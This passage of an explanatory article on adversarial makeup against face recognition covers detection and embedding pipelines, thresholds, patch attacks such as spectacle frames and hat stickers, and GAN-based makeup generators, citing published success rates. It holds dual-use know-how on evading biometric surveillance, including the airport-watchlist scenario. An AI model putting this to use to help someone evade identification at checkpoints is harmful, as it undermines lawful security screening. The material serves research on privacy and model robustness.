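# Adversarial makeup attacks on face recognition and the case for diffusion-generated makeup

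## How does face recognition work, and how can makeup interfere with it?

Adversarial makeup is makeup whose colour and placement are chosen to stop a face recognition system from recognising the wearer or to make it mistake the wearer for someone else. It can be an edit to a photograph or real cosmetics on skin. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a trained model fail. Since 2024, several research groups have generated such makeup with diffusion models to try to make it look more like ordinary cosmetics. These models create images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

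In October 2026, protesters in Delhi demanded the resignation of India's Chief Election Commissioner over alleged irregularities in a revision of the electoral rolls. On 11 October the actor Richa Chadha posted a makeup tutorial on X as a defence against cameras, telling protesters that they were being filmed without their consent. The Indian Express reported that Chadha suggested drawing an extra eye or pair of lips, painting camouflage colours on the skin and hiding the eyebrows under concealer. An earlier post, covered in Hindustan Times' *Richa Chadha shares makeup tutorial to evade facial recognition amid anti-CEC protests*, paired a makeup video with advice to wear a mask, a cap and sunglasses. Protesters had reason to worry, since Delhi's police were already using face recognition during the protests of winter 2019–20, according to The News International's *India's use of facial recognition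 tech during protests causes stir*. In August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the practice.

The best-known precedent is CV Dazzle, which the American artist Adam Harvey created in 2010 for his master's thesis at New York University. It is named after the dazzle paint on First World War ships, whose bold shapes made a ship's size and direction hard to judge. *CV Dazzle*, the project's own page, describes its target as the Viola-Jones algorithm, then the usual program for finding faces in pictures. The algorithm ran each patch of an image through about 20 to 25 scoring stages, which together responded to dark areas around the eyes, the bridge of the nose, darkness under the nose and left-right symmetry. Makeup and hair that reversed the light and dark areas pushed the score below the point at which the program reported a face. Harvey tested five looks against four versions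 of the detector, and the only failure was the first look against the detector for profiles. The photographs resembled passport pictures, though, and Harvey warns that overhead light would change the outcome.

CV Dazzle targeted face detection, which determines whether a picture contains a face and where. Face recognition then determines whose face it is. The two use different algorithms with different weaknesses, and Harvey complains that writers keep confusing them. Because recognition depends on detection, CV Dazzle could prevent recognition without attacking the recognition software. This approach mostly no longer works. Security systems replaced Viola-Jones with neural networks between about 2013 and 2016, and since 2016 Harvey has advised against using the first five CV Dazzle looks. Research on adversarial makeup mostly lets the detector find the face and interferes with identification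 instead. Chadha's suggestions mix the two approaches. The Indian Express cautioned that the experimental evidence concerns makeup computed against particular models, so it doesn't show whether eyes and lips drawn freehand would work.

### From a photograph to a decision

A detector, today a neural network such as MTCNN or RetinaFace, first draws a box around each face in the frame. Software then locates five landmarks: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It rotates, scales and shifts the image to match these points as closely as possible to a fixed template, then crops away the rest. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, know of no deployed system that works differently. Makeup on the neck or in the hair therefore mostly falls outside the crop, and the software resamples the face, with any makeup on it, to a small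 square, often 112 by 112 pixels, before passing it to the recognition model.

The recognition model turns that square into an embedding, a list of numbers, commonly 512. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) reports that about 2 million pixel values in a surveillance scene are reduced to 12,544 pixels in the aligned crop, then to 512 numbers, and then to a single score.

The individual numbers have no plain meaning such as the width of a nose. Training makes them useful. FaceNet, an influential model from 2015, learned from photographs in threes: an anchor *a*, another photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of someone else. If f(x) is the embedding of image x, training pushes the model towards the following condition, which Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) set out in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*:

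‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α ≤ ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The embeddings of photographs of one person end up closer together than those of different people, by at least a margin α. ArcFace, a widely used later model, applies its margin to the angles between embeddings. Makeup can interfere with the embeddings because the model receives only pixels, without separate information about bone structure and pigment. A darker cheek or a shifted eyebrow edge changes the pixels and therefore the embedding.

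To compare two faces, the system calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A passport gate, which checks one claimed identity, makes one comparison. A watchlist system makes one for every person on the list and reports the best score if it passes the threshold.

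The threshold is the similarity score above which the system treats two faces as the same person. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance design that runs RetinaFace and ArcFace on live camera feeds, sets it at 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people in crowds, sets it at 0.72. These two values don't show which system is stricter, because the spread of scores depends on the model and on how the images are prepared, so a threshold means little outside the system it was tuned for.

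Raising the threshold lowers the false-accept rate (FAR), the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly declares the same, but raises the false-reject rate, the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly declares different. At a FAR of 1%, a search for one stranger's face among 10,000 stored faces would return about 100 false matches, so large watchlists need a much lower FAR. Papers on adversarial makeup usually use a nominal FAR of 1%, but Parlayıcı and colleagues found that thresholds copied from one paper to another can give a different rate.

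### What the makeup has to achieve

Suppose two photographs of one person score 0.62 against a threshold of 0.24, so the system reports a match. The person then puts on makeup that lowers the score to 0.18. A friend would still recognise the face, but the system now reports two different people. This is dodging, an attack meant to stop the system from recognising the wearer. Without makeup, the same person scores 0.05 with a stranger, too low for a match. Different makeup raises that score to 0.30, and the system matches the wearer to the stranger. This is impersonation, an attack meant to make the system recognise the wearer as a chosen other person. In terms of angles, the dodging makeup increases the angle between the wearer's embedding and the stored one from 52 to 80 degrees, while the impersonation makeup reduces the angle between the wearer's embedding and the stranger's from 87 to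 73 degrees.

Lowering the threshold makes impersonation easier and dodging harder. At 0.15, the impersonation makeup would still work but the dodging makeup would fail; at 0.35, the reverse would be true. Makeup that achieves one aim also may not achieve the other. For example, makeup that scores 0.30 with the stranger may leave the wearer at 0.45 with their own photograph, so a watchlist system that reports the highest-scoring match would still identify the wearer. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a successful impersonation did not guarantee a successful dodge.

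How an attacker finds the right colours depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate which colour change at each pixel would move the score fastest in the desired direction. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes white-box attacks as often impractical because operators restrict this access. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the architecture or parameters and can at most submit images and read the model's outputs, which someone walking past an airport camera cannot do.

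Attackers who can't inspect the target recognition model usually compute the makeup against a surrogate, a model they can inspect, such as a public copy of FaceNet. Transferability is how well that makeup then works against the target. It may work because recognition models all learn the same task, and an image that fools one often fools another. But a high score against a surrogate is weak evidence that the makeup will fool an untested system.

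Papers summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model makes the intended error. This rate doesn't show how far each score was from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.24, a dodge that lowers the similarity score to 0.23 counts the same as one that lowers it to 0.02, although a slightly different camera might undo the first.

A digital attack edits the image file after the photo is taken, so the attacker can set every pixel exactly. A physical attack changes what is in front of the camera. Makeup designed in a digital image can lose some of its effect on a real face, because the artist may not reproduce it exactly and because the lighting, head angle and lens change how it looks in the photo. Researchers call this loss the digital-to-physical gap.

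Many recent methods use an image generator to add the makeup, often by makeup transfer, which copies the makeup in one photograph onto the face in another. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a generator trained against a second network, which is itself trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to recover images from noise, without a second network to train against.

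Papers in this field often report four scores for image quality. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the statistics of a set of generated images are from those of real photographs, and lower is better. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images in decibels, and higher values mean closer copies. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch and reaches 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares a neural network's encodings of two images, and a low value means that people would probably find the images alike. When PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS is used to compare a photograph with makeup to the original without it, visible makeup worsens the score even if it suits the face, and none of the four scores measures whether anyone would wear the makeup.

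### What ordinary makeup does

Everyday makeup already disturbs face recognition somewhat, so adversarial makeup has to disturb it more. Antitza Dantcheva, Cunjian Chen and Arun Ross conducted the first systematic study of makeup's effect in 2012, using two datasets of their own. YMU (YouTube Makeup) contains images from makeup tutorials, two of each woman before makeup and two after. The study used 99 women, and West Virginia University's *Makeup Dataset* page now lists 151. For VMU (Virtual Makeup), the researchers used software to add lipstick, eye makeup or both to photographs of 51 women.

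*Makeup challenges automated face recognition systems* (SPIE Newsroom, 2013) describes the YMU experiment, which ran four recognition programs on pairs of photographs in which both faces were bare, both wore makeup, or only one did. The programs did clearly worst on the mixed pairs. *Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition* (Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch, 2019) reports equal error rates for one of the programs, meaning the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. On YMU the rate was 3.78% without makeup and 15.89% with it. On subsets of VMU, where the makeup was added by software, it stayed between 2.90% and 5.44%. Software makeup may be milder, but the VMU pictures also came from a controlled collection, while the YouTube tutorials used for YMU vary in light and camera, so the comparison proves little. Eye makeup had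 the strongest effect. Programs that worked on greyscale images also did worse, so hue alone cannot explain the errors.

Those programs, which compared hand-designed measures of texture, are long obsolete. Rathgeb and colleagues expected deep networks, with their far larger training sets, to cope better with makeup. Later work mostly supports this, though makeup still has some effect. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) removed every photograph with detectable eye or lip makeup from sets of women's faces, and the similarity scores between remaining photographs of the same woman shifted upwards. It also tested whether makeup makes different women look more alike, and found that photographs of different women scored as more similar, on average, without makeup.

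A later paper, *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology* (2021), equalised the share of made-up faces among men and women in two datasets. Women's false rejections fell in one dataset, and the gap between women and men narrowed in the other. The balancing discarded photographs, which also changed whose faces remained, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Guetta and colleagues found a larger effect in a corridor experiment at Ben-Gurion University, where random everyday makeup cut the share of video frames in which ArcFace identified the participant from 47.57% to 33.73%. ArcFace failed to identify even bare faces in more than half the frames, so many scores were probably near the threshold, where a small change can alter the result.

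Makeup can also help recognition when both photographs show a similar style. Rathgeb and colleagues cite a study in which identification rose from about 85% to about 95% with makeup of intermediate strength. A skilled artist can also use makeup to imitate a particular person without any computation. Rathgeb and colleagues credit *Spoofing Faces Using Makeup* (Chen, Dantcheva and colleagues, 2017) with evidence that this works against face recognition.

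Bold paint interferes more with recognition if it covers enough of the face. In *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) collected 500 pairs of web photographs, half with tattoos and half with paint. At a FAR of 0.1%, ArcFace rejected none of the people whose decoration covered less than a third of the face, 4.1% of those with one to two thirds covered, and 30.9% of those with more. These figures include faces that the software could not process at all. The face detector MTCNN found no face in 20.4% of the most heavily covered pictures.

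In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing Chadha's advice. They painted a random geometric pattern on 20 volunteers, and the mean accuracy of ten recognition models fell from 0.995 to 0.949. The best pattern optimised against a model lowered it to 0.802. Eyes and lips painted freehand are more like the random pattern, so in good light they would probably prevent few protesters from being matched.

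### Who wants adversarial makeup

Researchers present the same method as an attack or as protection, depending on whom they imagine using it. Guetta and colleagues imagine a person on an airport blacklist who has to get past both the cameras and the guards. A patterned hat or pair of spectacles raises suspicion, and staff often ask people to take such things off, but makeup in everyday colours stays on.

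Borsukiewicz and colleagues, whose work the Luxembourg Army funded, intend their patterns for lawful protests and parades. They concede that criminals could use the patterns too, but argue that covering the face is simpler and hides a person better. The same argument applies to protesters, but Harvey notes that some cities ban masks, which partly explains why a protester might use paint instead.

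People who post photographs of themselves have a different problem, because recognition systems index the pictures without their consent. They can edit a picture before uploading it, so they don't need a physical disguise. *AuraMask* (2026), which develops image filters for this purpose, assumes that a recognition system will compare an altered photograph with an unaltered one. The filter therefore has to stop the system from matching a new picture to the old ones already in circulation. Dodging is the natural aim here, though some privacy tools use impersonation and make the picture match a decoy, so that a search returns somebody else. Outside privacy, impersonation is mostly useful for getting into someone else's phone or account.

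Researchers also attack recognition systems to find out how they fail. Wang and colleagues gathered 40 papers from 2016 to 2024 on physical attacks. In most of them, volunteers wore glasses, stickers or masks in a laboratory, and the researchers ran photographs of the volunteers through public models or commercial services. In a few, people tried to unlock phones such as the iPhone 11 or pass the face check in the payment app Alipay. In those tests, the experimenters controlled neither the software nor the threshold for a match.

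## Why cover the whole face instead of using a small patch?

Of the 40 physical attacks that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 25 use a hat, a mask, a pair of glasses or a sticker, and only five use makeup. Most of the 25 rely on an adversarial patch, a strong pattern that stays within a small area and makes the recognition model err. The survey describes a patched photograph with this equation:

x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

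Here x is the original photograph, p is the pattern, and M is the mask, a grid with a 1 for each pixel the pattern covers and a 0 for the rest. The pattern replaces the original pixels where M is 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The equation doesn't limit how much p may differ from the skin underneath.

Makeup fits the same equation with two changes. The mask usually covers more of the face, and its values can lie between 0 and 1, because skin shows through most cosmetics. Borsukiewicz and colleagues simulated their face paint with a value of 0.4, so each painted pixel was 40% paint and 60% skin.

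A third option is to change every pixel of the face very slightly. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried this in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) on digital photographs of 20 people. The changes averaged 1.7 levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, probably too little for anyone to see, and every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded. But when the researchers printed a pattern and scanned it, the average error was 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as large as the changes. An attack on a real face therefore needs stronger changes, which a patch concentrates in one place and makeup can spread out.

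### What patches have achieved

Sharif and colleagues put their pattern on spectacle frames, which took up about 6.5% of the face image. A program started with solid-coloured frames and adjusted them step by step to fool the model on a set of photographs of the wearer. At each step it shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern would still work if the glasses slipped a little. It also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly, and colours that the printer could not reproduce. The computation took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing a pair cost about 22 cents.

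Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without exterior windows. They attacked two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of the photographs, and impersonation in 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target. The smaller network misidentified a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs. That rate fell to 48% when a match required at least 85% confidence. The researchers had full access to both networks, which picked the most likely name from a short list instead of comparing embeddings. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how well the frames would work against a modern watchlist system.

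The standard frames failed in every photograph of one wearer, the only person in the smaller network's training set who wore glasses. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, let him evade recognition in 80% of the photographs but were more conspicuous. A follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous than earlier ones.

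In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) moved the patch from the face to a hat. They printed a rectangular sticker on an ordinary colour printer and attached it to a hat pulled down almost to the eyes. Their program simulated how the sticker would bend and tilt on the hat, then changed the sticker's colours to lower the cosine similarity between the wearer's embedding and a reference embedding of the same person. Ten people aged 5 to 36 tried the stickers against ArcFace. The similarity fell by more than 0.5 for eight of them, and the other two were children under 10. It stayed above 0.2 for only one person.

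The comparison photographs showed each person in the same hat without the sticker, so the hidden forehead can't explain the drop. Komkov and Petiushko did not report a success rate because it would vary with the threshold, which by their figures ranges from 0.328 to 0.823 for ArcFace, depending on the false acceptance rate. The stickers also worked against other models, but less well.

Four of the ten people then posed with their heads at different angles. When they leaned forward, more of the sticker was visible and the similarity stayed below 0.2. The similarity rose gradually as they raised their heads. Komkov and Petiushko concluded that a larger visible sticker lowers the similarity, and they suggested covering the whole hat. But the test included only four people, and tilting the head also changes how much of the face is visible.

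*SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate the most recent of these patches, which are designed for impersonation. The method converts photographs of the attacker and the target into the diffusion model's internal code, mixes the two, and adjusts the mixture while the model removes noise from it. The adjustment is meant to move the patch away from the attacker's features and towards the target's, and to raise the cosine similarity between the patched face and the target. Software then fits the patch to the face as a mask. On 500 pairs of faces from each of two datasets, the method succeeded in 93.2% to 98.0% of attempts against ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, after an average of 11 to 54 queries to the recognition model. Without the aim of moving the patch towards the target's features, the success rate against ArcFace on one dataset fell from 98.0% to 54.6%.

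There are reasons to be cautious about these rates. The paper presents the attack as black-box, but the algorithm follows the gradient of a loss that includes the attacked model's output, and the paper doesn't show how an attacker could get that gradient from queries alone. Against three commercial services, patches made with FaceNet succeeded in 0% to 6% of attempts. Patches made with three models together did better, succeeding in 75.5% of attempts on Face++, 19.5% on iFLYTEK and 5.5% on Aliyun. All the masks were digital, and none was printed or worn.

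It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the diffusion model. In the same comparison, an older method that moves an ordinary sticker around the face reached 63.4% against ArcFace, using an average of 507 queries. A face mask is much larger than a sticker, so some of the difference may come from the extra area.

### How a larger area allows a fainter change

One explanation for why these attacks work is that small changes add up. Each unit in a neural network responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so many slight changes in the same direction can produce a large change in the output. A linear model shows what this means for makeup. Suppose that, for small changes to a given photograph, the similarity score behaves like a weighted sum of the N pixel values:

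s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Each x_i is the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 1, and its weight w_i is the amount by which the score changes per unit of brightness. An attacker who wants to raise the score, and may change each of n pixels by at most e, should brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total change is:

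e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|) = e × Σ|w_i|

To lower the score, the attacker does the opposite. If the weights are about equally large across the face, the effect is proportional to e × n, the amplitude times the number of pixels.

A patch covering 6% of a 112 by 112 pixel aligned crop changes 753 pixels. At an amplitude of 0.5, half the full brightness range, the product of amplitude and pixel count (e × n) is about 376. Makeup covering 50% of the crop changes 6,272 pixels and reaches the same product at an amplitude of 0.06, or about 15 levels out of 255, which is about eight times fainter. An attacker who doesn't mind being conspicuous could instead keep the amplitude at 0.5 and raise the product to 3,136.

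The whole-face experiment fits this explanation, since changes of 1.7 levels per pixel were enough when Sharif and colleagues could change every pixel of the face. But they could also choose each pixel's change separately, which nobody can do with a makeup brush.

### Where the argument weakens

Makeup is smooth. If an area has one colour, all of its pixels become lighter or darker together, and the score changes by:

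e × |w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n| = e × |Σw_i|

A single colour shifts every pixel in the same direction, so the positive and negative weights mostly cancel. Suppose four pixels have weights of 0.30, −0.20, 0.25 and −0.30, and each pixel changes by e. Choosing the direction for each pixel separately changes the score by 1.05e, which is 21 times the 0.05e change from a single colour.

Over a large area, the loss can be much worse. Suppose all 6,272 weights have the same size but random signs. Their sum is then typically about √6,272, or 79, times the size of a single weight. At an amplitude of 0.06, the makeup has an effect of about 5, compared with 376 for the patch on the same scale. Even at the maximum amplitude of 1, the makeup's effect would be only about 79.

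Dividing the makeup into areas of different colours recovers some of the effect, because the designer can choose whether to lighten or darken each area. With k equal areas, the typical sum grows to √(kn), so ten areas would raise the effect from about 5 to about 15. Assuming random signs is pessimistic, because neighbouring weights probably often agree, since a shadow or the edge of an eyebrow spans many pixels. The designer can also put the borders between colours where the signs change.

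Borsukiewicz and colleagues' patterns are consistent with this. Their program could choose the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons, and the best patterns usually had many narrow stripes. They set a minimum stripe width of one-sixteenth of the image, or 7 pixels on a 112-pixel crop, because narrower stripes would be impractical to paint. Patterns on frames and hat stickers also have to be fairly smooth, and both research teams penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, but a printer can still reproduce much finer detail than a person painting a face.

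The linear model is also a good approximation only for small changes. A strong patch can add a false feature, such as an imitation eyebrow, which a faint wash of colour over the cheeks could not do. Komkov and Petiushko noticed that their stickers often resembled raised eyebrows, and when the program could adjust the sticker's position, it always moved the sticker down towards the eyes.

Covering more of the face also takes more work and creates more places to make a mistake. The 15-level change in the example is smaller than the average error that Sharif and colleagues measured after printing and scanning. Random errors would partly cancel over thousands of pixels, but a lamp that tints the whole face, or a foundation that is slightly too dark, would shift all the pixels in the same direction.

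### Do recognition models resist local obstruction?

Borsukiewicz and colleagues give another reason to cover the whole face. They write that modern algorithms use information from all of it and are "highly robust to local attacks", such as hiding the most important pixels. They cite one paper for each of these claims.

The first, *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025), is by some of the same researchers. It used nine recognition models and photographs of 1,000 celebrities to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a match. Almost the whole face contributed, but the strongest contributions came from the centre. The nose alone accounted for 18.9% to 29.7% of the most important 1% of pixels.

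To check these estimates, the researchers turned pixels black and measured how much the similarity between photographs of the same person fell:

| Share of pixels turned black | Fall when the most important pixels were hidden | Fall when random pixels were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| 5% | 0.264 | 0.102 |
| 10% | 0.337 | 0.167 |

The average similarity on intact photographs was about 0.47, so blacking out the most important 10% of pixels removed around 70% of it. High robustness therefore seems unlikely. But the blacked-out pixels could be scattered over the face, so a compact sticker of the same total size might have a different effect.

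The results support covering more of the face, but with diminishing returns. Hiding the most important 1% of pixels lowered the similarity by 0.115, while each further percentage point, up to 10%, lowered it by only about 0.025 on average. The linear example treated all pixels as equally important, so it overstates how much a small, well-placed patch loses from its size. In one family of models, hiding under 2% of the pixels affected larger versions less than smaller ones, but hiding 5% or 10% affected them more. Covering more of the face may therefore be more worthwhile against the larger versions.

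The second cited paper, *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023), supports the claim only in part. It measured which areas of a photograph mattered most for a match by covering random squares 500 times and recording how the similarity score changed. In one set of examples, ArcFace still matched photographs in which masks or other objects hid part of the face, with slightly lower scores.

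Another test in the same paper suggests the opposite. Lu and colleagues masked the most important pixels in steps, from none to all of them, and measured after each step what share of same-person pairs ArcFace still recognised. On a standard dataset, the average over all the steps was 23.29%, while the model's accuracy on intact photographs was 99.53%. The average would be much higher if hiding the most important pixels made little difference. But the average doesn't show how far accuracy had fallen after the first 5% or 10% of pixels were masked, the range that matters for a small patch.

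The two papers support the first half of the claim, that recognition models use most of the face, much better than the second half. Hiding pixels is also a poor test of resistance to patches, because a blank cover only removes information about the wearer, while an adversarial pattern adds misleading information. The hat sticker lowered ArcFace's similarity score by more than 0.5 in most cases without hiding any more of the face than the hat already did.

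### Choosing between a patch and makeup

None of these experiments shows that wide makeup is stronger than a good patch. The spectacle frames defeated networks from 2016 that the researchers could inspect, while the painted patterns of Borsukiewicz and colleagues were tested mostly on newer models and used one design for everybody. A fair comparison would test both on the same people with the same models and thresholds. The earlier paper Adv-Makeup compared its eye shadow method with patches, but eye shadow covers only a small part of the face.

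Makeup's main advantage should be that it is less conspicuous. In their survey, Wang and colleagues judge from the literature, rather than from measurements, that makeup is the most natural-looking of the disguises and stickers are the easiest to notice. How conspicuous makeup is also depends on how the designer uses the extra area. A faint change spread over the face may look like ordinary makeup, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues used the area for bold stripes and chevrons, which are more noticeable than most glasses.

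Sharif and colleagues argue that glasses are a better disguise than heavy makeup, which attracts attention. Because people wear glasses every day, the wearer can plausibly blame a failed match on chance. But the researchers concede that properly measuring how noticeable their frames are would require studies with human observers, which they left to future work.

Patches are easier to make and use. Someone with the finished file can print the frames or the sticker, put them on in seconds and wear them again the next day. Makeup has to be reapplied each time, and the survey describes it as more complex to apply and less consistent in its effect. Painting one of the bold patterns took 5 to 10 minutes, and the three painters got faster with practice. More delicate makeup would probably take longer.

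As Guetta and colleagues argue, guards at a staffed checkpoint can't have makeup removed as easily as glasses or a hat, though it is uncertain how often they ask for that. The volunteers with painted faces took about as long to wash the paint off as the painters had taken to apply it, so asking every traveller with suspicious makeup to wash would hold up the queue. But a suspicious guard can compare the face with the passport photograph instead. At an unattended camera, nobody can ask for a patch to be removed, so being easy to remove is much less of a disadvantage.

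## How was adversarial makeup generated before diffusion models?

Most programs for generating adversarial makeup before 2024 were GANs that performed makeup transfer, with an added penalty for makeup that failed to fool a recognition model. *Generating Adversarial Examples By Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhu, Lu and Chiang, 2019) was the first attempt. It transferred eye makeup onto a digital photograph and hid noise in the made-up areas, where viewers expect the colours to differ from bare skin. The attack was white-box, and its pixel-level noise was too fine to apply with a makeup brush.

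### Adv-Makeup

In *Adv-Makeup*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to solve both problems. They generated only eye shadow, because eye makeup is common and easy to apply, and because the area around the eyes helps models tell faces apart.

The program first finds the landmarks around the eyes and cuts out that region, O. A generator G adds eye shadow to it, and a second network D estimates the probability that the result comes from a photograph of real makeup. The generator's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

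L_gen = log(1 − D(G(O)))

The loss falls as D becomes more convinced that the eye shadow is real.

Pasting the region back onto the face would leave a visible edge, so a blending step adds three more losses. The gradient loss keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels close to those in the original photograph and, around the eyes, to those in the generated eye shadow. This preserves detail while letting colours shift to match the surrounding skin. The content and style losses use VGG16, an image classification network, to keep the shapes around the eyes and the overall look of the picture close to the original.

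The attack itself is an impersonation. For a recognition model F, its loss is:

T = 1 − cos(F(target), F(made-up face))

Yin and colleagues used three surrogate models and tested the makeup on a fourth. An attack trained on several surrogates can still exploit quirks that only those models share, so they added meta-learning, which rehearses the move to an unfamiliar model during training. Suppose the surrogates are IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace. In one round, the program might hold back MobileFace. It adjusts a temporary copy of the generator to fool IR152, then measures how well the copy's eye shadow fools MobileFace. It does the same with a copy adjusted to fool IRSE50. Finally, it updates the real generator to reduce this total:

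Σᵢ [Tᵢ(θ) + T_held(θᵢ′)] + L_gen + 0.1 × (L_grad + L_content + L_style)

θ is the generator's parameters, θᵢ′ is the parameters of the copy adjusted to model i, and T_held is the attack loss on the held-out model. A change that exploits a quirk found only in IR152 barely reduces T_held, so training favours changes that work on both models.

The tests used 1,000 pairs of faces from each of two datasets, with thresholds set for a nominal FAR of 1%. On a makeup dataset of high-quality photographs, the eye shadow succeeded in 44.8% of attempts, averaged over the four models. A digital version of the hat sticker reached 24.0% and the spectacle frames 21.4%. On LFW, a collection of mostly low-quality web photographs, the rates were 13.2%, 10.6% and 7.6% respectively.

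These results favour makeup over patches, especially since the eye shadow covered less of the face. But Yin and colleagues kept each rival method's original settings, and Komkov and Petiushko had designed their hat sticker to fool a single model. Some of the eye shadow's advantage may therefore come from training on three surrogates. Meta-learning explains little of the advantage, since the generator still reached 43.0% on the makeup dataset and 11.4% on LFW when the researchers trained it on the three surrogates without meta-learning.

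For the physical test, the researchers made the eye shadow into temporary tattoos and stuck them around the eyes of 20 people, balanced by gender and age. They tested whether the commercial services Face++ and Microsoft would mistake these people for 20 targets. The tattoos succeeded more often than the hat and the glasses over a range of thresholds, though the paper gives these results only as curves. Example photographs also suggest that the tattoos worked better when the wearer turned their head. A tattoo can reproduce colours and edges that are hard to copy with a brush, so the experiment provides little evidence about eye shadow applied by hand.

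The blending wasn't fully successful either, and two later papers criticise the sharp edges that Adv-Makeup leaves around the eyes. The usual image-quality scores don't reflect this fault. Adv-Makeup has an excellent FID of about 4, for example, probably because it leaves most of the photograph unchanged.

### AMT-GAN

*Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended the makeup to the whole face. Its program, AMT-GAN, copies the makeup from a reference photograph onto a user's photograph and makes the result resemble a chosen target person to a recognition model. It is meant for photographs people post online.

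Makeup transfer has a training problem, because there are few pairs of photographs that show the same face in the same pose with and without a given style. Programs often get around this with cycle consistency. The generator G transfers the makeup from y to x, then transfers the bare look of x back onto the result. If it has changed only the makeup, it should recover the original photograph:

G(G(x, y), x) ≈ x

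Cycle consistency is the basis of CycleGAN, the type of network behind the hand-painted makeup in *Real-World Adversarial Examples involving Makeup Application* (2021).

Hu and colleagues found that adversarial makeup disrupts this cycle. The first transfer produces a picture designed to mislead neural networks. G is also a neural network, so the picture may cause it to misread the face and fail to recover x. Training then penalizes G for the failed recovery, which conflicts with the goal of the attack and damages the makeup.

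Their solution was a regularisation module, H, a network that cleans the picture between the two transfers. H learns to keep the face and makeup looking the same while restoring the embedding of the original person. The cycle becomes:

H(G(H(G(x, y)), x)) ≈ x

The generator can therefore produce adversarial makeup without having to read it back. Its total loss has five terms:

L = 10 L_GAN + 10 L_cycle + 5 L_attack + 2 L_makeup + 5 L_self

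L_GAN rewards realistic pictures, and L_cycle measures how well the new cycle recovers the original. L_attack is the cosine distance from the target, averaged over three surrogate models. Before calculating it, the program randomly resizes some pictures and adds noise to them to discourage makeup that works only on one exact arrangement of pixels. L_makeup compares the colours of the lips, eye shadow and skin with those in the reference. L_self measures how much the photograph changes when it is used as its own reference.

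In tests on four recognition models and two datasets, AMT-GAN's success rate ranged from 16.6% to 89.6% and averaged 52.8%. Adv-Makeup averaged 14.7% in the same tests. But TIP-IM, a privacy tool that adds noise instead of makeup, averaged 50.1% and did much better than AMT-GAN against FaceNet. On CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity portraits, TIP-IM fooled FaceNet in 40.7% of attempts and AMT-GAN in 16.6%. Overall, whole-face makeup therefore fooled the models only slightly more often than noise did.

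The commercial results were also weaker than they first appear. AMT-GAN's pictures scored an average confidence of 64.6 on Face++ and 53.5 on Aliyun for a match with the target, higher than any rival's. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the companies' recommended thresholds as 69.1 for Face++ and 69 for Aliyun. If the same thresholds applied a year earlier, the average score was too low to count as a match on either service.

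The regularisation module improved the pictures only slightly by the usual measures. Adding it lowered FID from 37.5 to 34.4, while PSGAN, the ordinary makeup transfer program that AMT-GAN is based on, scored 27.7. The example pictures made without the module show false shadows and misplaced makeup. Hu and colleagues concede that the full program still misaligns facial features slightly in some pictures. The program also works better on women, which they attribute to a training set with too few men.

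### CLIP2Protect

AMT-GAN's users must supply a reference photograph, and the program must be retrained for each target. CLIP2Protect, published in 2023, requires neither. The user describes the makeup in words, such as "red lipstick", and the program searches for a version of the user's face that fits the description and fools the surrogates.

The search is over the latent codes of StyleGAN2, a GAN already trained to generate realistic faces. StyleGAN2 builds each face from a latent code of 18 lists of 512 numbers. Small changes to the code usually produce another plausible face, whereas small changes to individual pixels can look like noise.

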